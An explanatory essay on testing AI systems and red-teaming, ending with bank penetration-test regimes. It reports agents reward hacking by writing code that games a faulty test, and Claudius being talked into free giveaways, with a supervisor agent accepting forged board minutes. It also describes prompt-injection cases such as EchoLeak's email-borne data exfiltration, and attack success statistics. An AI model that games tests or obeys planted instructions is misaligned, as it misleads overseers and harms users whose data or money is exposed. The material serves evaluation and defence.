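Testing an AI agent alone can miss failures that depend on the presence of other agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one automated test was wrong, so correct code would always fail it. The instructions forbade code written specially to pass the tests and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent that wrote such code anyway was reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

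Vaid found that 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, then put agents in teams with a shared record of one another's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, with unchanged weights. A test of the model alone would have badly underestimated how often it cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

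Teamwork does not explain all of the cheating, because a third of the team agents cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions stating that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When agents working alone received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when they did not receive it and saw an empty record. Whoever wrote the sentence was describing how the checks worked and probably did not realize that agents would read it as permission to cheat.

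Catching the cheat did not fully prevent its spread either. Vaid added an AI reviewer, which approved only one of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it went on to cheat. This is close to a textbook interaction failure. The reviewer would get an excellent score on a test that counted its rejections, but the test would not show that the next agent could learn a working method from the record.

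The effect did not appear in every model or on every problem. Claude Opus 5.5, from Anthropic, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread among neighbours on one problem, but on a second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test. The results show that a model's behaviour can change greatly among other agents, but not how often this happens in working systems.

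Vaid recommends that developers test models while giving them access to other agents' graded work. This would be fairly easy, since the record was only a file that the agents could open, and a tester can write one in advance. A tester can therefore find this failure in a model-level test after thinking to include the right file. Reproducing the behavior of Bean's participants in such a test is much harder.

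### Errors in the other direction

A model-level test can also make a system look more dangerous than it is. One study reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, traced that figure to 64 answers to variants of only four cases. The test required the model to answer with a single letter and did not let it ask questions, so it did not resemble an ordinary conversation.

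In an asthma case written by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the emergency option in none of 25 attempts when it had to answer with a letter, and recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. But in their second experiment, which used the original study's 60 cases and six models, accuracy was slightly lower with free-text messages and answers (78.7%) than with the original format (81.8%). In the four emergency cases, advice was not urgent enough 50% of the time with free text, compared with 17% in the original format.

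Much of that rise came from scoring. All the free-text failures were advice to see a doctor the same day, which the scale counted as care within 24 to 48 hours. Many answers also told the patient to go to hospital if they had some further sign, and a single-message test can't show what the patient would have reported next. The researchers did not test ChatGPT Health itself, and no patients took part, so the true rate in use could be higher or lower than these figures. They did establish that the score from testing a model alone depends partly on the form of the test.

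Tests of dangerous knowledge raise the same problem with higher stakes. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult written questions published in 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored most of the specialists who took it. The research organisation Active Site and its partners tested whether such models enable beginners to do laboratory work that had previously required training. In their study, published in 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, they randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either language models and the internet or the internet alone.

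Of the participants with the models, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. The difference is about one person and is not statistically significant. The trial therefore gives no sign of the large increase that people might have expected from the written scores.

People who had the models did better on four of the five individual tasks, so the trial does not show that the models were useless. On one of these tasks, 68.8% of people with the models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, although that difference also fell just short of statistical significance. The combined estimate was that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished everything that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also tested only novices using models from mid-2025,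 so it cannot rule out a larger benefit for experts or from later models.

In both the Oxford study and the laboratory trial, people got less out of the models than the models' own scores suggested. This gap is a failure in a medical assistant, but it is reassuring when the model's knowledge is dangerous.

### An attempt to combine the tests

In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) to study these differences. It evaluates the same applications at three levels. In model testing, evaluators check whether an application does what its developer claims. In red teaming, people try to make it break its rules. In field testing, people use it as they ordinarily would, and evaluators study what happens. These levels roughly parallel the layers that Weidinger and colleagues proposed, which start with capability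 and move outward.

The pilot used harmless tasks. One application had to recommend films and television programmes without revealing spoilers, which were a safe stand-in for private information. In a model test, the tester would ask it directly how a film ends. A red-teamer might pretend to have seen the film already. In a field test, someone might ask whether a film is suitable for children and learn the ending by accident.

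*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* describes a public red-teaming exercise held with the pilot in September and October 2024. Any adult living in the United States could apply, and 457 people enrolled. They attacked three language models in three settings, trying to extract spoilers, harmful dietary advice, and travel plans that were wrong or made no sense. The red team for a later exercise on office software was drawn from the 30 highest scorers. The paper presents this as evidence that large public exercises are workable, but it does not give the attackers' success rate or compare their findings with those from the other two levels. That comparison would show what each kind of test adds, but it requires putting the same application through all three.

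### Is safety a property of the model?

In a 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that many people wrongly treat safety as a property of the model. Their main example is a phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. The text may be indistinguishable from an honest business email, and the harm comes from the link and the sender. A model asked to write the text has no information about either. Refusing every such request would make it useless for ordinary correspondence, but agreeing will sometimes help a criminal.

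Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences should mostly lie outside the model, for example in software that scans incoming email. They still consider red teaming useful, mainly as early warning of what attackers may soon be able to do. They think outsiders whose incentives match the public's should lead it.

The argument is convincing for harms that depend on information the model doesn't have, but less convincing as a general claim. In Vaid's experiments, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5 had the same rule and saw the same kind of record, yet one nearly always cheated and the other never did, so the difference lay in the models. But Tan and colleagues found that two products performed differently even though they shared a model. Some differences in safety seem to come from the model, some from the deployment, and some only from particular combinations of the two. Vaid mentions one such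 complication, another team's finding that an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

Model-level tests also have practical advantages. A developer can run them before release, before any customer is at risk, and repeat them with every new version. One model may serve thousands of deployments, so correcting a fault in the model saves each of them from having to find it separately. Most companies that build on the model could not afford to look for the fault themselves. When a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, there may be no filter, approver or contract between the model and its users, so tests before publication may be the developer's last chance to find a problem.

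Cost and time are weaker arguments against testing with people than they appear. Bean and colleagues paid their participants £2.25 each, about £3,000 in total. The doctors' and researchers' time would have added a good deal to that, but a company that can afford to train or deploy a medical model can afford such a study. Collecting all the responses took eight weeks. Publication came 16 months after that, but a company testing its own product would not have to wait for a journal.

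The case for testing the model alone is strongest for dangerous abilities. If skilled testers cannot get a model to find a serious flaw in a piece of software under any conditions they devise, most products built on it will not be able to find one either. This inference can fail, because a product may add tools or combine several models, and testers may miss an ability the model has. Still, one careful test supports a conclusion about many deployments, which a study of a single deployment cannot do. A high score is harder to interpret. As the laboratory trial illustrates, it shows that harm may be possible but not how much a particular group could do with the model.

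| Test | Failures it can detect in principle | Failures it will miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | Missing knowledge, dangerous abilities, unequal treatment in the test data | Anything that depends on real users, other software or a change in the cases |
| Model in a simulated setting | Bad reactions to conditions the testers imagined, such as a record of accepted cheats | Conditions nobody imagined, and much of how people behave |
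| Red-team attack on the product | Ways for a determined person to get round the controls | Harm to ordinary users who are not trying to cause any |
| Trial with users | Withheld information, misunderstood answers, ignored advice | Habits that take months to form, and the effects of real stakes |
| Monitored pilot on live cases | New kinds of case, problems with rollout, conflicts with existing routines | Rare events, and harm that nobody records |

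The bank with the refund agent could use most of these in turn. It could test the model on forged receipts, then let the agent read a file of earlier refunds that includes some improper ones marked as paid. It could then ask fifty people to file a claim for a damaged purchase and see how many leave out something the agent needs. It would try the agent on real claims, at a few branches, only after those tests.

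The order matters because a live pilot exposes people to the failures it finds. Amsterdam learned that Smart Check was unfair by running it on people applying for welfare. Faults that an earlier test could catch should be found before the pilot begins.

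## How do testers attack an AI product and the software around it?

Before the bank lets its refund agent handle real claims, it can ask a red team to attack the whole product, including the mailbox, the connection to the ledger and the permission to pay. Microsoft's AI red team has done this on a large scale. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), its account of that work, warns that other parts of a product are often easier to attack than the model.

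### An engagement from start to finish

Security specialists call a testing job like this an engagement. Microsoft's team starts an engagement by identifying a harm an attacker might cause, then works out how the attacker could cause it. For the refund agent, the harm might be that a thief receives refunds meant for someone else. Testers who start with a favourite technique instead can end up with a list of odd but harmless outputs.

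The testers then map the product by listing everything the agent reads and who can write it. Anyone can send an email or a receipt, but only staff can edit the refund rules. They also list everything the agent can do, such as posting refunds and looking up customers' records. The dangerous routes are those that let a stranger's text influence a powerful action. The testers enter through the easiest one, which here is probably an attachment to a claim.

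One weakness is often not enough, so testers try to chain several. Suppose a planted line in a receipt gets the agent to mention another customer's recent refunds in its reply. This leaks private information, but the bank has lost no money. However, the help desk checks callers' identities by asking about recent refunds, so an attacker could use the leaked details to pass the check and then change the account that refunds go to. The team that runs the agent and the team that runs the help desk might each consider their own weakness minor.

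Microsoft's team describes a real attack that chained several steps. The testers first learned the names of a product's internal functions by prompting it in languages that are scarce in training data. They then planted instructions that made the product write a script calling those functions, and the script extracted private user data. They wrote all the prompts by hand.

Testers need to record the exact input, the versions of the model and the other software, each action the agent took, and how many attempts succeeded. They need to count successes because a model can respond differently to the same input. If an attack worked three times in twenty before a repair, one failed attempt afterwards is weak evidence that the repair worked.

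After the repair, the testers attack again. Microsoft's team calls these rounds break-fix cycles and expects to need several, since a repair can introduce a new weakness. It doesn't expect to remove every flaw, so it aims to make an attack take more resources than it is worth. The bank should also run honest claims through the repaired agent, because a filter that rejects any receipt with unusual text might stop the attack but also block refunds to customers whose receipts are in Welsh.

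### The weakness was in the video software

In one of Microsoft's cases, a product that used generative AI to process videos relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video files. A flaw in that version meant that an attacker could upload a specially made video to make the server send requests to internal systems the attacker could not reach directly. The developers updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network so that a similar flaw in future would do less damage.

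No test of the model would have found this, but an ordinary inventory of outdated software might have, and it would have been much cheaper than a red team.

The case illustrates the report's lesson that simple attacks on a system often work better than sophisticated attacks on its model. Many academic attacks use gradients, which measure how small changes to an input would alter a model's output. Calculating gradients normally requires access to the model's internal numbers, which an outsider attacking a commercial product seldom has. A handwritten prompt or an old bug may work just as well. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) similarly argues that AI red teams often overlook easier ways to achieve the same result.

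Microsoft bases this lesson on experience rather than measurement. Its report does not compare the success of simple and sophisticated attacks on the same products. The lesson probably holds best for products that nobody has attacked before, because developers close the easy routes first.

### EchoLeak: an outsider's email among internal files

Prompt injection works because a model receives its developers' instructions, the user's question and any retrieved documents as one body of text, with nothing that reliably separates what it should obey from what it should only read. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards and testing, describes this as a new form of an old security problem, the failure to keep trusted instructions apart from untrusted data. Researchers call the attack direct when the attacker types instructions to the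 model, and indirect when the attacker's instructions are in an email, file or web page.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions by searching their emails and files. Researchers at the security company Aim found that an outsider could plant instructions in an ordinary-looking email to an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve that email along with confidential files. The instructions then led Copilot to put confidential details into its answer in a form that the employee's software automatically sent to an outside server, without the employee clicking on anything.

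The boundary that failed was the one between outside and inside. Copilot had permission to read confidential files because it worked for the employee, but a stranger's email could influence what it did with them. Three further controls might still have stopped the leak:

- A filter looked for planted instructions, but missed these because they read like a normal business request to a person.
- Another filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but did not recognise every form a link could take.
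- A browser rule blocked connections to unapproved addresses, but one approved Microsoft service could pass a request on to an outsider.

The browser rule worked as configured. Testing it alone would have shown that it blocked unapproved addresses, but a tester would also have had to ask how an attacker could use the approved services.

Aim reported the problem privately to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fully fixed it on its own servers in May, and both companies disclosed it in June. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the attack against a customer. Among other remedies, Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping outside content separate from internal documents and labelling it as material the model must not obey. They note that Microsoft reportedly added options to exclude external emails from Copilot's searches. Excluding these emails restores the separation between outside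 and internal content, but makes Copilot less useful to someone who wants a summary of a supplier's emails.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world attack of its kind on a production system. That is doubtful, because other security researchers had demonstrated indirect injections against commercial products in 2024. EchoLeak was also only demonstrated, not used to steal data.

### How often do attacks succeed?

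Public competitions and government tests give some idea of how often attacks work, whereas a single case shows only that an attack is possible. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute attacked an agent in AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces where an agent comes across planted instructions while doing a legitimate task. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports a competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a later competition run by the security company Gray Swan. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) instead reports on attacks its own researchers wrote and on their attempts to reproduce published ones.

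| Test | Target | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% with the best existing attack, 81% with the best new one |
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | 22 models | 27.1% for indirect injection, 5.7% for direct |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 13 models | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) to 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | None of 140 multi-step attacks, none of 40 reproductions |

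The falling numbers do not measure progress, because each test had different attackers, tasks and ways of counting. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a red team that makes one successful attack and stops, and so reports a 100% success rate. If the team also made 99 attacks that failed, it would report 1%, although the model would be just as vulnerable.

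CAISI's result shows how much an attack's success depends on the attacker's effort. Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted existing attacks fairly well, so the testers developed new ones against it, using some of the tasks in one simulated office. They then measured the new attacks' success on tasks they had held back. The attacks also worked in the other three simulated settings, which suggests that a real attacker might not need to know the target in detail. The model is now old, but the method would apply equally to a new one.

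Repeating attacks also raised their average success rate, from 57% to 80% when CAISI tried each one 25 times on a set of five harmful tasks. If every attack had had an independent 57% chance on each try, at least one of the 25 tries would almost certainly have succeeded. The 80% figure therefore implies that some attacks fail nearly every time and others nearly always work. CAISI recommends reporting results for each task because an average can hide the difference between sending a harmless email and running a malicious program.

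The 464 participants in the Gray Swan competition had to make an agent do something harmful and, in nearly every scenario, leave no sign of it in the reply to the user. In one scenario, they had to get an assistant that was checking for urgent emails to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Unlike most real attackers, participants could see the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their success rates as an upper bound for attacks with a single planted message. They did not test attackers who adapt over several exchanges with the agent.

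Despite Claude Opus 4.5's 0.5% attack success rate, participants found at least one successful attack on it in 13 of 37 scenarios. Those attacks were also unusually effective against the other models, working 44% to 81% of the time against each. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more capable models were not consistently more robust, so a bank cannot assume that a more capable model is safer.

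The 140 failed attacks in the browser study are compatible with these results, since a success rate of 0.5% would produce fewer than one success in 140 attempts on average. The study suggests that published success rates go out of date quickly, and that a bank using a recent model should not rely on a figure for a 2024 model. It does not show how the same models would fare against hundreds of people competing for prizes.

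A large number of successful attacks can also be misleading, because many may be copies. In the Gray Swan data, one participant's 63 nearly identical submissions, which all presented the situation as a simulation with a control panel, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. Counting distinct weaknesses would give developers more useful information than counting successes.

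*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes how four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. Gray Swan has repeated its competition several times. It has also started a three-week public contest with large prizes for injections against "production agent harnesses", according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools, so this contest comes closer to attacking real products than the earlier ones did.

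### Seventy journalists and a vending machine

People without security training can also attack a product, often by talking to it. In November 2025, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs installed a shop in the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal*. An agent called Claudius, based on Anthropic's Claude models, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers through the workplace chat program Slack. The shop was a cabinet and a fridge with no locks or sensors. Claudius started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 on a single purchase, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*.

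The *Journal*'s Joanna Stern told the story in an article that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished.

Claudius followed its rules when it had only a handful of customers. Then the newsroom opened the chat to nearly 70 journalists. One spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a day of free goods. Another claimed that Claudius was breaking a company rule, which he had made up, about disclosing someone's identity in the chat. He demanded that it stop charging, and it cut every price to zero. Claudius also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, and gave both away. A PlayStation costs several times the $80 limit, so either nobody enforced the limit or a person approved the purchase. By then the shop was more than $1,000 in the red, although the journalists later returned the console.

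Anthropic then introduced a newer model and a second agent, Seymour Cash, to act as chief executive and supervise Claudius. For a while Claudius refused discounts and special requests. Then the journalist who had invented the Soviet history forged a document stating that the company existed to bring fun to the newsroom, along with minutes of a board meeting that never happened. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Cash's authority and all profit-making. Claudius passed this on to Cash, who eventually accepted it, and everything was free again.

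Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) gives figures from the company's own office shops, where it had also added Cash as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and Cash approved Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. The business became more profitable over this period, perhaps despite Cash. Anthropic had also changed the model and added tools, and its staff had grown tired of haggling, so the figures do not isolate Cash's effect.

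Cash was a poor safeguard partly because it ran on the same model as Claudius and, as Anthropic acknowledges, shared many of its weaknesses. As with the refund approver, the supervisor tends to miss the mistakes the agent makes. In the newsroom, Cash also learned of the supposed board decision from Claudius and had no independent list of board members. A different model might have been more suspicious, but a fixed record of who could change prices would have helped any model in that role. Anthropic found that procedures worked better than pressure from a supervisor. One of its most effective changes was requiring Claudius to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

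The trial was useful for finding weaknesses, but it was a poor measure of how likely failures are in ordinary use. The journalists were unusually persuasive and had nothing to lose, and Anthropic said the version they tested had fewer safeguards than the models its customers use. Anthropic and Andon also suggested that Claudius lost track of its goals as the conversation history grew. If so, a short test would have missed the problem.

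### Testing against a specification

The vending machine had a fairly clear purpose, to make a profit, so everyone could recognise failure. Wang and colleagues, researchers at the AI company Scale AI, want red teams to work from similarly clear statements of what each product must and must not do. They argue that no single definition of harmful behaviour suits all products, since a violent scene may be acceptable in a tool for novelists but not in a maths tutor for children. Testers can try to make an agent break a rule such as "The agent must never pay without a matching purchase", but "The agent must be responsible" is too vague to test this way.

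Wang and colleagues also want tests to reflect realistic threats. Someone attacking a commercial product can't make unlimited attempts, because the company may notice and ban the account. CAISI's 25 repetitions would therefore be realistic against the refund agent only if the bank let a customer send 25 suspicious claims. Because monitoring can stop an attack, Wang and colleagues want testers to attack it too, by trying to complete a harmful task without setting off an alarm. They also recommend testing safeguards both together and separately, since two filters that miss the same attacks are little better than one.

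In *AI Red Teaming*, written for CISA, the US agency responsible for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks, Spring and Bawa argue that AI red teaming belongs inside ordinary software testing. They say older software also has the safety risks, unreliability in new situations and unpredictable output that others cite as reasons to treat AI as a separate discipline. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine killed several patients because a software flaw allowed operations to happen in the wrong order. Such flaws are hard to reproduce, much like a prompt injection that works only some of the time.

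Their argument about unpredictability is partly confused. They cite Rice's theorem, which states that no general procedure can determine every interesting property of every program's behaviour. The theorem is about what one can prove, and it applies even to programs that involve no chance. Still, their practical conclusion is sensible. Microsoft's video flaw was an ordinary software fault with an ordinary repair, and a company with separate AI and software testers could easily have assigned neither group to look for it.

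Prompt injection fits ordinary testing less well. Developers can replace a faulty video program and confirm that the flaw has gone, but training a model to resist injections usually makes successful ones rarer without ruling them out. Poireault (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that Ariel Fogel of the software security organisation OWASP still considered it an "unresolved problem" in June 2026. Ordinary testing can accommodate this only if the bank decides in advance what failure rate it will accept and limits what the agent can do when an injection succeeds.

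### Harms that nobody wrote down

A specification can list only what its writers thought of, and Majumdar and colleagues point out that no amount of testing before release can anticipate every problem. Testers who just work through a list can confirm only that the product avoids the harms its developers already had in mind.

The objection is weaker when the specification names outcomes instead of attacks. Microsoft could have written "no confidential file may reach an outsider" without foreseeing EchoLeak's route, and a red team testing that rule could have searched for any way to break it. Hazard analysis begins in much the same way. Majumdar and colleagues themselves call for this kind of specification by asking organisations to state what a system must never do.

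Testers would still miss some harms. In Anthropic's office, an employee asked Claudius to agree now on a price for a large quantity of onions to be bought in January, and both agents were ready to sign. Another employee then pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. The rule "obey the law" would have covered the contract in principle, but a tester would be unlikely to think of testing it. Anthropic learned of the problem because it let many people make whatever requests they liked, and one of them happened to know about the ban.

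Wang and colleagues accept much of this. They ask red teams to look for harms outside the specification and to anticipate future risks, since a specification cannot cover threats that arise after it is written. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* likewise distinguishes red teaming from benchmarks, which measure harms already defined. When models gain new abilities, Microsoft's team explores what could go wrong and helps define the harms that later tests will measure. In one case, it examined whether a language model combined with synthetic speech could run a scam automatically.

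The problem is harder when the company knows about a harm and profits from it. Wang and colleagues observe that a company may benefit from an addictive product, even if the addiction is bad for some users. Such a company is unlikely to list addiction as a failure in its product specification, so a red team that follows the specification will not report it. The same could happen with unfair treatment. Wang and colleagues want product specifications to take priority over "abstract social biases", but the bias that Amsterdam found in its welfare system was a concrete fault in a particular product. A city or a bank can write fairness into the specification if someone with influence over the document wants it there.

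## How do red teams attack a bank's live operations?

A bank could fix every weakness in its refund agent and still lose money to a thief who persuades the help desk to reset an employee's password and then logs in to the ledger directly. A threat-led penetration test covers such routes too. It is an authorised attack on an organisation's live systems, modelled on intelligence about real attackers. The employees who defend those systems do not know it is a test.

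British regulators have used these tests since 2014 under a scheme called CBEST. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (its arm for supervising banks and insurers) and the Financial Conduct Authority agree on a list of firms and ask them to take part. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, a firm can also volunteer, and the regulators can ask for a test to check repairs made after an incident.

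### A CBEST test from start to finish

The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* divides a test into four phases that take 9 to 12 months in total, on average. The test begins with a letter from the regulator, which then picks the bank's important business services, meaning those whose disruption could threaten the financial system or the bank itself, or cause customers intolerable harm. Refunds would probably not qualify, but ordinary payments would, and if both run through the same old ledger, attackers might reach payments through the refund agent. The bank lists the systems behind each service and agrees with the regulator on what the attackers will try to do to them: steal data, alter it or make the system unavailable.

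Only a small control group inside the bank knows about the test. It consists of senior people at the top of the reporting chain for security incidents and, usually, one expert on each system. If the defenders raise the alarm, their report eventually reaches someone who knows it is a test and can keep the bank from shutting down its payments. The group gives the project a code name and must tell the regulator at once if it suspects that others have found out about the test.

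The bank hires accredited outside companies to gather the intelligence and carry out the attack. Their contracts have to be in place before the work starts, because breaking into a computer without permission is a crime under the Computer Misuse Act.

The intelligence company spends about ten weeks studying the bank as an attacker would. It looks for leaked documents and exposed servers, and works out which real attackers might target the bank and how they operate. One candidate is Scattered Spider, a criminal group that has persuaded help desks to reset passwords, according to the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic*. The company turns its research into fictional scenarios that draw on real attacks. The bank supplies some inside information to speed up the work, since real attackers may have months to prepare and don't have to obey the law.

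The attack itself lasts about 14 weeks. In a scenario based on Scattered Spider, a tester might call the help desk and pose as an employee who has lost her phone. Once the testers had access to her account, they could search shared folders for the password that the bank's automated programs use to log in to the ledger. These steps test the help desk worker, the procedure for checking callers and the bank's technology. If the testers get stuck, the control group can give them a "leg up", such as a working password, so that they have time to test the defences further in. They have to mention this help in their report.

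In every CBEST assessment, the participants also discuss attacks by a malicious employee or through a supplier. For these attacks, the testers may start with a real employee's profile and device.

Afterwards, the attacking company interviews the defenders and assesses how well they detected and responded to the attack. The regulator receives this assessment without the bank vetting it first. The attackers also say what they think they could have achieved with more time. The test has no pass or fail grade. The bank draws up a plan for repairs, and the regulator comments on it and then tracks the work for six to twelve months or longer.

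Because the bank chooses and pays the testers, both have a reason to make the results look good. The guide makes testers responsible for telling the regulator if they suspect that the bank has kept weak systems out of the test, warned its defenders or pressed for a favourable report.

### Why attack the real systems?

The regulators require red teams to test production systems, the ones that serve customers, unless there is a legal or ethical obstacle. A replica of the bank's network might run the same software, but it would probably not contain the spreadsheet in which someone has saved a password. The test is also partly of the bank's staff, and a replica would not have an analyst who has already dealt with forty false alarms that morning.

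Attacking live systems could interrupt real payments, so the control group assesses the risks beforehand and can halt the test at any time. The testers usually report to the group every week. If a scenario calls for destruction, such as deleting the ledger, the testers can stop once they have shown that they could do it. The test may also exclude physical attacks and floods of traffic that overwhelm a service.

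A CBEST can therefore show that an attacker could reach the ledger, but not how the bank would cope for a week without it. The Bank of England examines that kind of disruption through operational stress tests, including a 2026 exercise on the failure of a cloud supplier, described in *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*. US regulators have no equivalent of CBEST and rely more on tabletop exercises, according to American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics*.

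### The European Union's version

The European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018 and let countries choose whether to adopt it. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has made such tests compulsory for selected firms. The central bank has revised TIBER-EU to match DORA, so it now serves as guidance for carrying out the required tests.

| | CBEST | DORA and TIBER-EU |
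|---|---|---|
| Who must test | Firms the regulators ask | Firms the authorities select, mainly for their importance to the financial system |
| How often | When the regulators ask, as part of normal supervision | At least every three years, unless the authority sets a different interval |
| Who may attack | An accredited outside company | Outside testers, or the firm's own staff if the authority approves |
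| Afterwards | Interviews with the defenders, and a review workshop | A compulsory joint replay by attackers and defenders |

DORA limits a firm's use of its own staff as testers. Every third test must use outside testers, and banks that the European Central Bank classes as significant must use them every time. The threat intelligence must always come from an outside company. A bank's own testers know its systems well, but they may share its blind spots and find it awkward to expose a colleague's mistake.

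In the replay, the attackers and defenders go through the test together and compare what each side did and saw. Suppose the testers report that nobody at the refund bank reacted when they stole a password on the twelfth day. During the replay, the defenders check their logs and find that an alarm did go off, but an analyst dismissed it because the same alarm had gone off every night that month. The bank now knows it needs to fix the alarm's settings. Without the replay, it might have bought a new detection system instead.

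### What the testers found

The 2025 thematic report, which the regulators published in January 2026, covers 13 assessments and 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per assessment. This figure does not measure how easy the firms were to attack, because the report does not give the number of failed attempts and testers are sometimes given help. The regulators had not included this kind of analysis before, so there are no earlier figures to compare it with.

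The regulators also do not count weaknesses by type, so outsiders cannot tell how many firms had weak passwords. They do describe the common problems, many of which resemble those in the Bank of England's 2023 and 2024 reports.

| Area | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords | Stored where many staff could find them | Weak, or stored as plain text | Weak, or stored as plain text |
| Permissions | Too broad, for people and programs | Too broad, especially for administrators | Too broad, for administrators and programs |
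| Networks | Poorly separated | Poorly separated, including development from live systems | Poorly separated, including development from live systems |
| Set-up of systems | Insecure settings | Insecure settings, missing updates | Insecure settings, missing updates |
| Detection | Missing logs, or logs deleted too soon | Poorly tuned monitoring, unnoticed data theft | Poorly tuned monitoring, unnoticed data theft |
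| Staff | Technical details revealed online | Details revealed online, staff deceived by phishing | The same, plus help desks that did not check callers |
| Stored data | Inadequate protection | Not listed | Weak encryption |

An ordinary audit could find many of these weaknesses one at a time. A CBEST assessment also tests whether an attacker could combine them to reach an important service, and whether anyone would notice.

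A live test can also expose problems that arise only during an attack. In 2024, some firms had no separate channel for discussing an incident, so an intruder in the network could watch the defenders plan how to remove him. This could happen even if a firm's messaging system worked properly. Some firms were also unable to contain the testers after detecting them.

According to the reports, firms with mature security were more likely in 2023 to disrupt even the most sophisticated or persistent attackers, and some specialist teams responded quickly enough to remove the testers before they could affect an important service.

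### Do the weaknesses return because nobody repairs them?

The published reports give only weak evidence that the tested firms failed to make repairs. Each report covers only the firms in the latest cycle and doesn't name them. A test takes most of a year and the repairs can take another, so few firms are likely to appear in two successive reports. The plain-text passwords found in 2024 and 2025 were probably at different banks.

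Broad categories also make recurrence more likely. A capable team with 14 weeks will probably find one badly stored password somewhere in a bank with tens of thousands of employees, so "weak passwords" could appear every year even if most banks were steadily improving.

Recurrence among different firms would still be disappointing, because the regulators publish these findings so that firms outside the latest cycle can fix the same faults before they are tested. If newly tested firms keep having weaknesses that the regulators described a year or two earlier, the advice is not spreading very well.

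The 2025 report also warns that quick fixes often leave the underlying cause in place, so vulnerabilities recur. For example, a bank might change the password that the testers found but still let staff keep passwords in spreadsheets. The regulators do not report how often this happens.

Apparent improvements are equally hard to interpret. When firms were scored on how they handle information about threats in 2023 and 2024, day-to-day intelligence work was among their weakest areas. In 2025, most firms rated it their strongest. The firms may have improved, or the regulators may have tested different firms. The 2025 scores were also self-assessments.

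Results from repeat tests of the same firms would show whether the firms had made lasting repairs, which the annual lists cannot show. The regulators could publish, without naming anyone, how many of the weaknesses from a firm's previous test the new testers exploited again. The comparison would be imperfect, because the regulators encourage firms to change testers each time and a new team may try different things.

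A critic quoted in Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* calls CBESTs "limited point in time assessments" and wants them to supplement continuous automated checks. The critic seems right about the most common faults. An employee can save a password in a shared folder the day after the testers leave, and a program that searches the folders every night would find it much sooner than the next CBEST would.

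### When attackers use AI

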